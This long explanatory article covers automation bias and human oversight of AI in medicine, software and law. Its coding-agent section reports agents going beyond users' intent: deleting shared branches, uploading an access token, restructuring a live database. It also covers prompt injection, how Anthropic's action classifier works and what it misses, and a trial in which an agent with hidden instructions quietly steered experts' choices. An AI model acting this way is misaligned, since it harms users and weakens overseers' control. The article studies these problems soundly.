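In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. This is surprising, but it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if the order made no difference. The trial better supports the more modest conclusion that giving an independent answer first did not protect these participants from a failing system. They could still abandon that answer when the AI contradicted it.

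Real failures would probably be less extreme than a slide to zero in 40 cases, and doctors would have other information about the patient. But they could last much longer. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers independently tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the model's overall record hard to judge. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers, who can compare results across many patients, should share the job of detecting malfunctions.

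### Outcome data that did not correct the AI

Feedback on results did not solve this problem in two experiments that researchers published in July 2026. They asked a total of 223 physicians to decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had labelled as more or less sensitive to it. The labels were wrong, because the treatment worked moderately and equally well for both groups of patients in one experiment and did not work for anybody in the other.

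The physicians could see how patients fared, but in both experiments they trusted the labels. According to Digital Health Insights, physicians in the first experiment said afterwards that following the AI's recommendations had been mostly correct.

A false label can affect which evidence a doctor collects. In an invented example, half of all patients recover whether or not they get a useless treatment. A doctor who believes the labels treats 80 of 100 "sensitive" patients and 20 of 100 "insensitive" ones, then sees 40 recoveries after treatment in the first group and only 10 in the second, which seems to confirm the labels. The doctor would discover the mistake only by comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, which are all 50%. The physicians may have had other reasons for believing the AI.

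Because the disease was fictitious, the physicians had no medical knowledge with which to question the label. A cardiologist using a familiar drug would be better able to doubt such a label. But results in ordinary practice are much slower and messier than in an experiment, so doctors may be even less likely to correct their beliefs by observing them.

People may over-trust advice in general, not just advice from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. In the trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran, by contrast, only the AI label had a significant effect. Players may have seen little point in an expert's opinion about a stranger, whereas doctors have good reason to listen to a specialist.

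Teaching doctors about AI does not reliably prevent the problem either. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. Those shown suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those shown unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

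### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence for AI assistance comes from the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other group, a commercial AI system rated each woman's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

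This cut the number of readings by 44%, from 2 per woman to 1.12. Since at least one radiologist read every mammogram, a second must have read about 12% of them.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

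Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next, or within two years of the last screening. The readers overlooked some of them. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. Screening therefore found more cancers in the AI group without a higher rate of false alarms.

The trial's final results, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026), do not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although news reports often described a 12% fall. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they did. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers found would never have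 caused harm.

MASAI's workflow had a radiologist read every mammogram and used the AI largely to decide where a second reader would be most useful. Radiologists did not have to approve a long list of the AI's diagnoses. The workflow still depended on the AI, because a cancer it scored 9 or lower did not get a second reader who might have caught it. The interval cancer rate suggests that any cancers missed this way did not outweigh the gains. But because the trial compared two complete workflows, it cannot show how individual radiologists behaved when the AI was wrong.

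### How assistance can do harm and still help overall

A reader who does much worse when the AI is wrong can do better on average, provided that the AI is usually right. Suppose that an AI misses a share *e* of cancers. Assistance raises the radiologists' sensitivity by *g* percentage points on the cancers the AI finds and lowers it by *l* points on those it misses. The overall change is

change in sensitivity = (1 − *e*)*g* − *el*

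Assistance helps overall if *g* is greater than *el*/(1 − *e*). In the British eye-tracking study, *l* was 32 points. The table shows the gain needed to offset a loss of that size.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain needed on the cancers it finds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 30% | 13.7 points |
| 50% | 32 points |

MASAI's 6.7-point rise in sensitivity is therefore compatible with serious over-trust. If the AI had missed 10% of cancers and lowered radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 points, an 11-point gain on the rest would have produced the same overall result. This is only an illustration, because neither study measured these quantities for the other's AI system.

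Experiments on over-trust need many wrong outputs to have enough mistakes to study, so they are a poor guide to the balance of harm and benefit in a clinic, which depends on *e*. They can still show how people respond when a mistake occurs. Sánchez points out that the evidence of benefit comes from large trials and the evidence of harm from small or weaker studies, partly because researchers usually design trials to detect benefit. Weak evidence of harm therefore doesn't prove that the harm is small.

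AI can improve diagnosis on average and still harm some patients, such as a woman whose cancer a radiologist misses with AI but would have found without it. The patients it harms are different from those it helps, and the average doesn't identify either group. Inexperienced doctors may account for much of both the benefit and the harm. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of AI for finding collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese experiment in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were also the most susceptible to wrong suggestions.

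The balance could change as doctors get used to the AI. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Bainbridge's account of fading skill would predict this drop, but the study had no control group, so a change in the patients could also explain it. If the doctors' skill did decline, they will become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and a trial of a year or two may be too short to detect this.

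### Malpractice and the incentive to agree

A doctor who disagrees with an AI may also have to defend that decision in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) describes research with mock jurors. In the main experiment, published in 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan and what it had found.

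Participants judged cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the brain bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. The radiologist's mistake was the same each time, so agreeing with a wrong AI gave the radiologist some legal protection.

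Information about the AI's errors reduced the effect. Among participants who learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, 48.8% held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed, about the same as when the AI had missed it. This is sensible because a flag from such a system is much weaker evidence that the radiologist should have seen something.

These participants judged only cases in which the AI had been right to disagree. Real lawsuits would be skewed in a similar way, because a radiologist who correctly dismisses 50 false alarms gives none of those patients a reason to sue, while a single wrong dismissal may lead to court. Accepting a false alarm usually means an unnecessary scan and some worry for the patient. The radiologist is therefore legally safest following up every flag, however poor the system, and human review would then filter out few false alarms. Michael Bernstein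 of Brown University, one of the researchers, told Bettelheim that he was concerned about such defensive medicine. Sánchez classes it as an untested hypothesis.

Few precedents show how real courts would treat these cases. People who read a short description online do not hear expert witnesses or argue with other jurors. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation can also be liable for the misdiagnosis. Still, doctors respond to the risks they expect, as did the American doctors who feared sanctions for departing from NarxCare's recommendations.

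A follow-up experiment in 2026 tested whether reviewing a scan twice reduces the blame a radiologist receives. In each version, the AI had flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had decided there was none. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the scan was reviewed once, compared with 53% when it was reviewed twice. That gives radiologists a reason to look again, but a second review takes time that the AI was supposed to save, and it may not improve the diagnosis. In the heart-sound trial, one group classified every recording twice, and in the last block its members often replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one.

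In November 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, asked for new federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product harms a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure could make it easier for doctors to defend a reasonable disagreement with the AI, since the mock jurors were more lenient once they knew the error rate. A liability shield that covered only doctors who followed the AI could discourage disagreement, because it would remove the legal risk of accepting a wrong answer but not the risk of rejecting a right one.

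## Permission prompts and advice from AI coding agents

Programmers who work with an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of its actions in a day, often from a line or two of text, whereas doctors who use diagnostic AI usually judge one patient at a time with the scan or recording in front of them. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people approved most of the dangerous commands that researchers had mixed in with ordinary ones. Agents also influence users by arguing for one reasonable method over another, which permission prompts don't cover.

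### What a permission prompt shows

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks on a user's computer. The user describes a goal, such as fixing a bug. The agent then reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, until it finishes or needs help. According to Anthropic's economic research team, users of the company's agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

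Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. The prompt showed the proposed action, and the user could approve it, reject it or tell the agent not to ask about such actions again.

Some of these actions can do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a database in live use. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. An agent may also misjudge what an action will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection).

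The text of a command often leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. For example, "git reset --hard" discards changes that a programmer has not yet committed to the project's history. This can destroy a day's work, but it is harmless if there are no such changes. Similarly, uploading code to a private destination is routine, but it is a leak if the destination is public. A user who doesn't remember whether there are uncommitted changes, or whether the destination is private, has to leave the prompt and check.

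### What the approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Anthropic took this contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9% of them, which is more than users did. Plans also probably deserve rejection more often than single commands do. A user may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else built. A plan also contains many steps, and an objection to any of them is a reason to reject it. If users independently objected to 3% of steps, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. Someone who has approved a plan has already agreed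 to much of what follows, so it makes sense for them to approve the commands that carry it out.

Users' settings are better evidence that people had stopped reviewing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, whereas Therac-25 operators had to press one key each time they resumed treatment.

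These users may have had good reasons. Somebody working on a disposable copy of a project has little to lose, and a prompt that is nearly always safe to approve wastes time. But a rule that allows every Python program also allows one that deletes files, without showing the user a prompt.

### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

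The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers had rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
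| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught fewer, probably because some commands were harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

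The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but fatigue during the session explains few of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. Had they all kept up the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. They may have had a habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work, not understood the commands, or not cared about a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If some testers clicked through prompts faster and so had seen more of them by then, part of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

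The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and programmers whose own files were at risk might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be careful, and agents' real mistakes are often less obvious than a planted command. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary work, though it would have to be a very large underestimate for people to match 89%.

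Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that among business customers who adopted automatic checking, people using it submitted about 25% more code changes. The published results of this test include no false override rate for either side.

### How the automatic checker decides

Anthropic's account of how it built the system includes false alarm rates for an earlier version of the classifier. Claude Code first allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits within the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to the classifier. Its fast first stage gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it at length and makes the final decision.

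| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 10,000 ordinary actions were ones Claude Code had taken for Anthropic's employees. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had stopped the agent or somebody had flagged the action afterwards. Because that sample is so small, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

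Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would stop 83 of them along with about 400 safe ones, so roughly one in six of the commands it stopped would be dangerous. Users who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and rejected 3% of all commands would stop about 14 dangerous ones and nearly 3,000 safe ones. Some of those safe commands would be sensible to reject, since people also reject commands they don't want.

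Even this weak review can be better than none. Under the earlier formula for unequal harms, counting every rejection of a safe command as a mistake, users' review would reduce total harm if letting a dangerous command through were more than about 220 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Losing a company's database could easily be that bad. The classifier would reduce total harm if the ratio were more than about five.

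A mistaken block does little harm because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. The user therefore sees far fewer prompts, and those that appear follow repeated blocks, which suggest that something may be wrong.

### The switch to checking by default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic checking would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. Large organisations still had to turn the feature on, but Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October, it said it would make the same change in most of its other Claude apps the following week, for the same individual and team plans.

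Anthropic supported the decision with data from sessions in May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each one. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of automatically checked ones. But these are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing overall harm also requires knowing how often each group was flagged. If safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones, for example, the automatic sessions would contain slightly more serious harm overall, about seven cases per 10,000 against six. People who chose automatic checking before it became the default may also have differed from those who didn't.

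Outside firms ran two further tests for Anthropic. In one, Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

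Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checking on. This is weak evidence that the checker works, because the models resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks off. The average success rate was then only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its earlier article said the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The case for the switch therefore depends on how most people treat the prompts. People who read them have reason to keep them, but under the new default, new users have to opt in.

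### Whether an AI checker escapes over-trust

A classifier doesn't become less careful after 50 prompts, but it can still rely on weak evidence. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to that action but does not authorise it. The extra reasoning in the classifier's second stage helped correct false alarms, but it also led the classifier to allow dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

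Anthropic designed the classifier so that the agent could not persuade it to approve an action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included that material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A longer record is harder to read, and Anthropic thinks the agent's framing may also have influenced the decision. An AI reviewer may therefore need protection from persuasive explanations, as a human reviewer does. But withholding this material also removes useful evidence. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

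Putting a person back in charge of an AI checker can bring back over-trust. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. They had 416 people check an AI's outputs for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions, either alone or with an AI assistant. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% for people working alone and 61.7% and 64.5% for people using two different assistants. But when the AI's output was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7% of the errors, while people with an assistant caught 20.6%. People with an assistant did better when the output was right, which offset the missed errors in the overall figure.

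This differs from Claude Code, where the classifier can block an action without having to persuade anyone. But it is a warning to organisations that plan to let reviewers make the decision with advice from an AI. If the AI adviser misses the same errors as the system under review, its agreement will look like confirmation to the reviewers.

### Designing agents for the reviewer's attention

Responses to approval fatigue include automatic checking and better prompts. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should give as much weight to the attention of the person overseeing an agent as to the agent's abilities. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

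Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to agents. A user has to pursue their own task while following a long stream of commands, plans and explanations that arrives faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts to cope. Experienced developers in one study the paper cites treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand over the work also get less practice at it.

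Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could affect the agents. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will favour such output, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. This mechanism is plausible, but they did not measure it.

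Several of their proposals concern how often an agent should ask and what it should show. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. It could ask only about consequential steps and offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation. Organisations could plant known errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention, much as Anthropic did in its test, and give people who miss them a break or more training. They could also have people regularly do the work without AI.

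Anthropic's results support Mitchell and colleagues' complaint about existing prompts, but they don't show that people would do as badly with better ones. Anthropic compared its classifier with an interface that interrupts people constantly and shows them little more than a command. It didn't test one that asked five questions a day and showed, for instance, which unsaved files a command would destroy. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they are willing to say no in some circumstances, but not that they reject the right plans.

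The two positions overlap more than the paper's title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks of properties that need no judgement, and Anthropic's system interrupts people less, leaving them more time for plans and finished code. They differ over who should judge an ambiguous case. Whether "clean up my branches" permits an agent to delete other people's copies depends on what the user meant, and the user knows that best. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat such requests as not covering the deletion, but the classifier sometimes misses a case and gets the answer wrong without asking the user.

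Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a process already under way. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that tools alone can prevent fatigue over long sessions. Much of their evidence about declining skills comes from other kinds of AI use or from people's own reports, so the size of the effect in programming is unclear. Their proposals also have drawbacks, since users may dislike being slowed down and an employer could use data about reviewers' attention to judge their performance.

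### Analysts who adopted the agent's preferences

Even a user who examined every command would have trouble noticing an agent's influence on choices that have no wrong answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied this influence in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* and summarised in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code.

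The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. Its board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it, and would expand it if the service raised farms' productivity by about 3% to 4%. Each analyst had to make four choices to reach a recommendation.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
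| Method | Compare changes over time | Compare farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Farms covered | Those using the service | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

Experts could defend either option in each row. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report.

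A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and the analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option that was, so 50% would have meant that the agent had no influence. An option's share of the choices was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If no analyst picked an option out of opposition to the agent, about 72% of the choices would have been different had the agent favoured the other option.

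Many analysts may have had no view of their own yet, since the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Accepting a competent colleague's suggestion is reasonable when both options are sound and time is short. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched, 53 points more than when it agreed, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). They may have found its argument convincing. But the agent's side was random, so an equally honest agent would have argued the opposite case to other analysts, and the evidence could not have favoured both.

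The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A reader of the explanations would have thought the analysts had reached their views independently. The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything, because people asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it rather than describe how they came to it.

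The trial had no group that received the same advice from a person, so it can't show that an AI is unusually persuasive. KIberblick points out that whoever speaks first in a meeting often has a similar effect. The analysts were new to farming and worked on a single task with invented data. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan for analysing the results only after the first 17 analysts had started. A gap as large as 86% against 50% still probably isn't due to chance, but the figure could be much lower among people who know their subject well.

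### Effects on the recommendation and on quality

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour expanding the service or ending it. The agent's leaning had a much smaller effect here, changing the share of analysts who recommended an option by 17 percentage points, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 35 points.

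Despite the weaker result, the analysts did not necessarily make the final decision independently. By then they were comparing an estimate with a threshold, which left less room for argument, and the agent had already influenced the estimate through the four earlier choices. In an unplanned additional analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the random leanings alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An organisation that carefully reviewed only the recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence on it.

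The agent also seems to have helped. IT之家 reports serious flaws of method or coding in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. However, the researchers did not assign the groups at random, and 11 of the 61 recruits chose to work without AI. The percentages therefore represent six of 11 people and three of 50. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a gap in flaws, but the 11 may already have been less skilled or less familiar with this kind of work.

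If the benefit is real, the influence is harder to deal with, because the obvious remedy of working without the agent would bring back more serious mistakes than it removed. Checking the finished analysis for errors would not help either, since every option was defensible. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the data scientist Stephen Turner worries about analyses that look sound but depend on choices the analysts barely considered.

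These choices matter more when many people use the same model. In a further test, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Three analysts who each consult that agent could therefore agree without having formed independent opinions. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent should give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before offering its own, but their trial tested neither change.

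## Laws that require human review to be real

Programmers can mostly choose how closely to review their coding agents, but when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, the law sometimes requires a person to take part. If such a law covers only fully automated decisions, an organisation can avoid it by having somebody click "approve". Legislators and courts in the European Union and Colorado have tried to close this loophole in different ways.

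A recruiter, for example, might have one hour to choose ten people to interview from 200 applicants ranked by software. If the recruiter spends the same time on each applicant, each gets 18 seconds, enough to glance at a CV but not to read it. The recruiter could instead spend three minutes on each of the top 20 and reject the other 180 without opening their applications. In both cases, a person has formally made every decision.

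### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

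The word "solely" in Article 22 creates the loophole. In guidance finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities warned that organisations could not escape it by fabricating human involvement. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance addresses a reviewer who never looks at the case, but it less clearly addresses one who makes a genuine decision by relying on somebody else's score.

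The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, faced that situation in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it worked, but kept secret how it weighted the factors. It argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

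The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under the ruling, how much a decision relies on the score matters more than who makes the final decision, but the court did not say how much reliance is enough. A high rate of agreement, such as the 95% reported for VioGén, cannot by itself establish whether there was enough reliance.

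When the recruiter opens only 20 applications, Article 22 probably covers the other 180 rejections, since only the ranking separated those applicants from the rest. If an outside company produced the ranking, that company may also have made an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling. Article 22 is harder to apply when the recruiter glances at all 200. The recruiter could then have advanced any applicant, and a rejected applicant has little chance of finding out whether 18 seconds of attention affected the decision.

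The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, has suggested a stricter approach, though not as an interpretation of the law. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it says, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and provide matching safeguards. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. Officers formally decided whether to send a suspect to a rehabilitation programme, but frequently followed the tool's prediction.

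### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system, whether or not a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, scoring people for credit and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Because the requirement isn't limited to "solely" automated decisions, an employer can't avoid it by adding a recruiter.

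The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

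Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each independently caught half of the false matches, only a quarter would get past both. The benefit would be smaller if both found the same false matches convincing, as is likely when they compare the same two photographs. The law allows an exception for policing, migration and border control, which are some of the main uses of the technology, where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

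These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

An employer could probably meet most of these requirements without giving the recruiter any more time. The software company could supply an override button, an explanation of the ranking and a warning about automation bias, and the employer could send the recruiter on a course. The Act sets no minimum review time. A regulator might argue that nobody can effectively oversee 200 rankings in an hour, or that "necessary support" includes enough time, but this would depend on how regulators and courts interpret the Act's general wording.

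### Awareness of bias and the conditions that cause it

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this division of duties because the provider must make people aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. In the example, the software company has to enable the recruiter to remain aware of over-reliance, while the employer decides that 200 applications should take an hour. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier could not find a reason for this in its legislative history.

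They also object that the Act requires awareness of the bias without doing enough about the design and working conditions that cause it. Under the Act, a system does not count as high-risk just because its design makes over-reliance especially likely. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, warnings and training did little to stop students over-relying on the aid, which supports the doubts about awareness.

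The criticism is somewhat less fair about design, because Article 14 does require an interface that makes effective oversight possible, though it doesn't specify what that interface should look like. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

Even a clearer duty would be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need some idea of what an unbiased person would have decided. A mistaken identification may be discovered later, but nobody will learn whether the applicant ranked 140th would have done the job better than the person the employer hired.

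### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and avoids part of this problem by shifting the burden of proof. It covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer could still claim that a recruiter saw the score and ignored it, and an applicant would find that hard to disprove.

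The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make this claim harder to defend. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), written for the recruiting industry, quotes the adopted text. If an employer reviews software's ranking, score, classification or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, the state presumes that the software's output influenced the decision.

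The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently examined substantial other information, had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach a different conclusion. A decision that went against the software's output also counts as evidence.

The rules include an example of a hiring manager who examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The state still presumes that the scores mattered, but the employer can probably rebut this presumption if it has evidence of the manager's review. It could not rebut it if the manager had simply hired the top name on a ranked list. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes that saying a human made the final call is not enough by itself to rebut the presumption.

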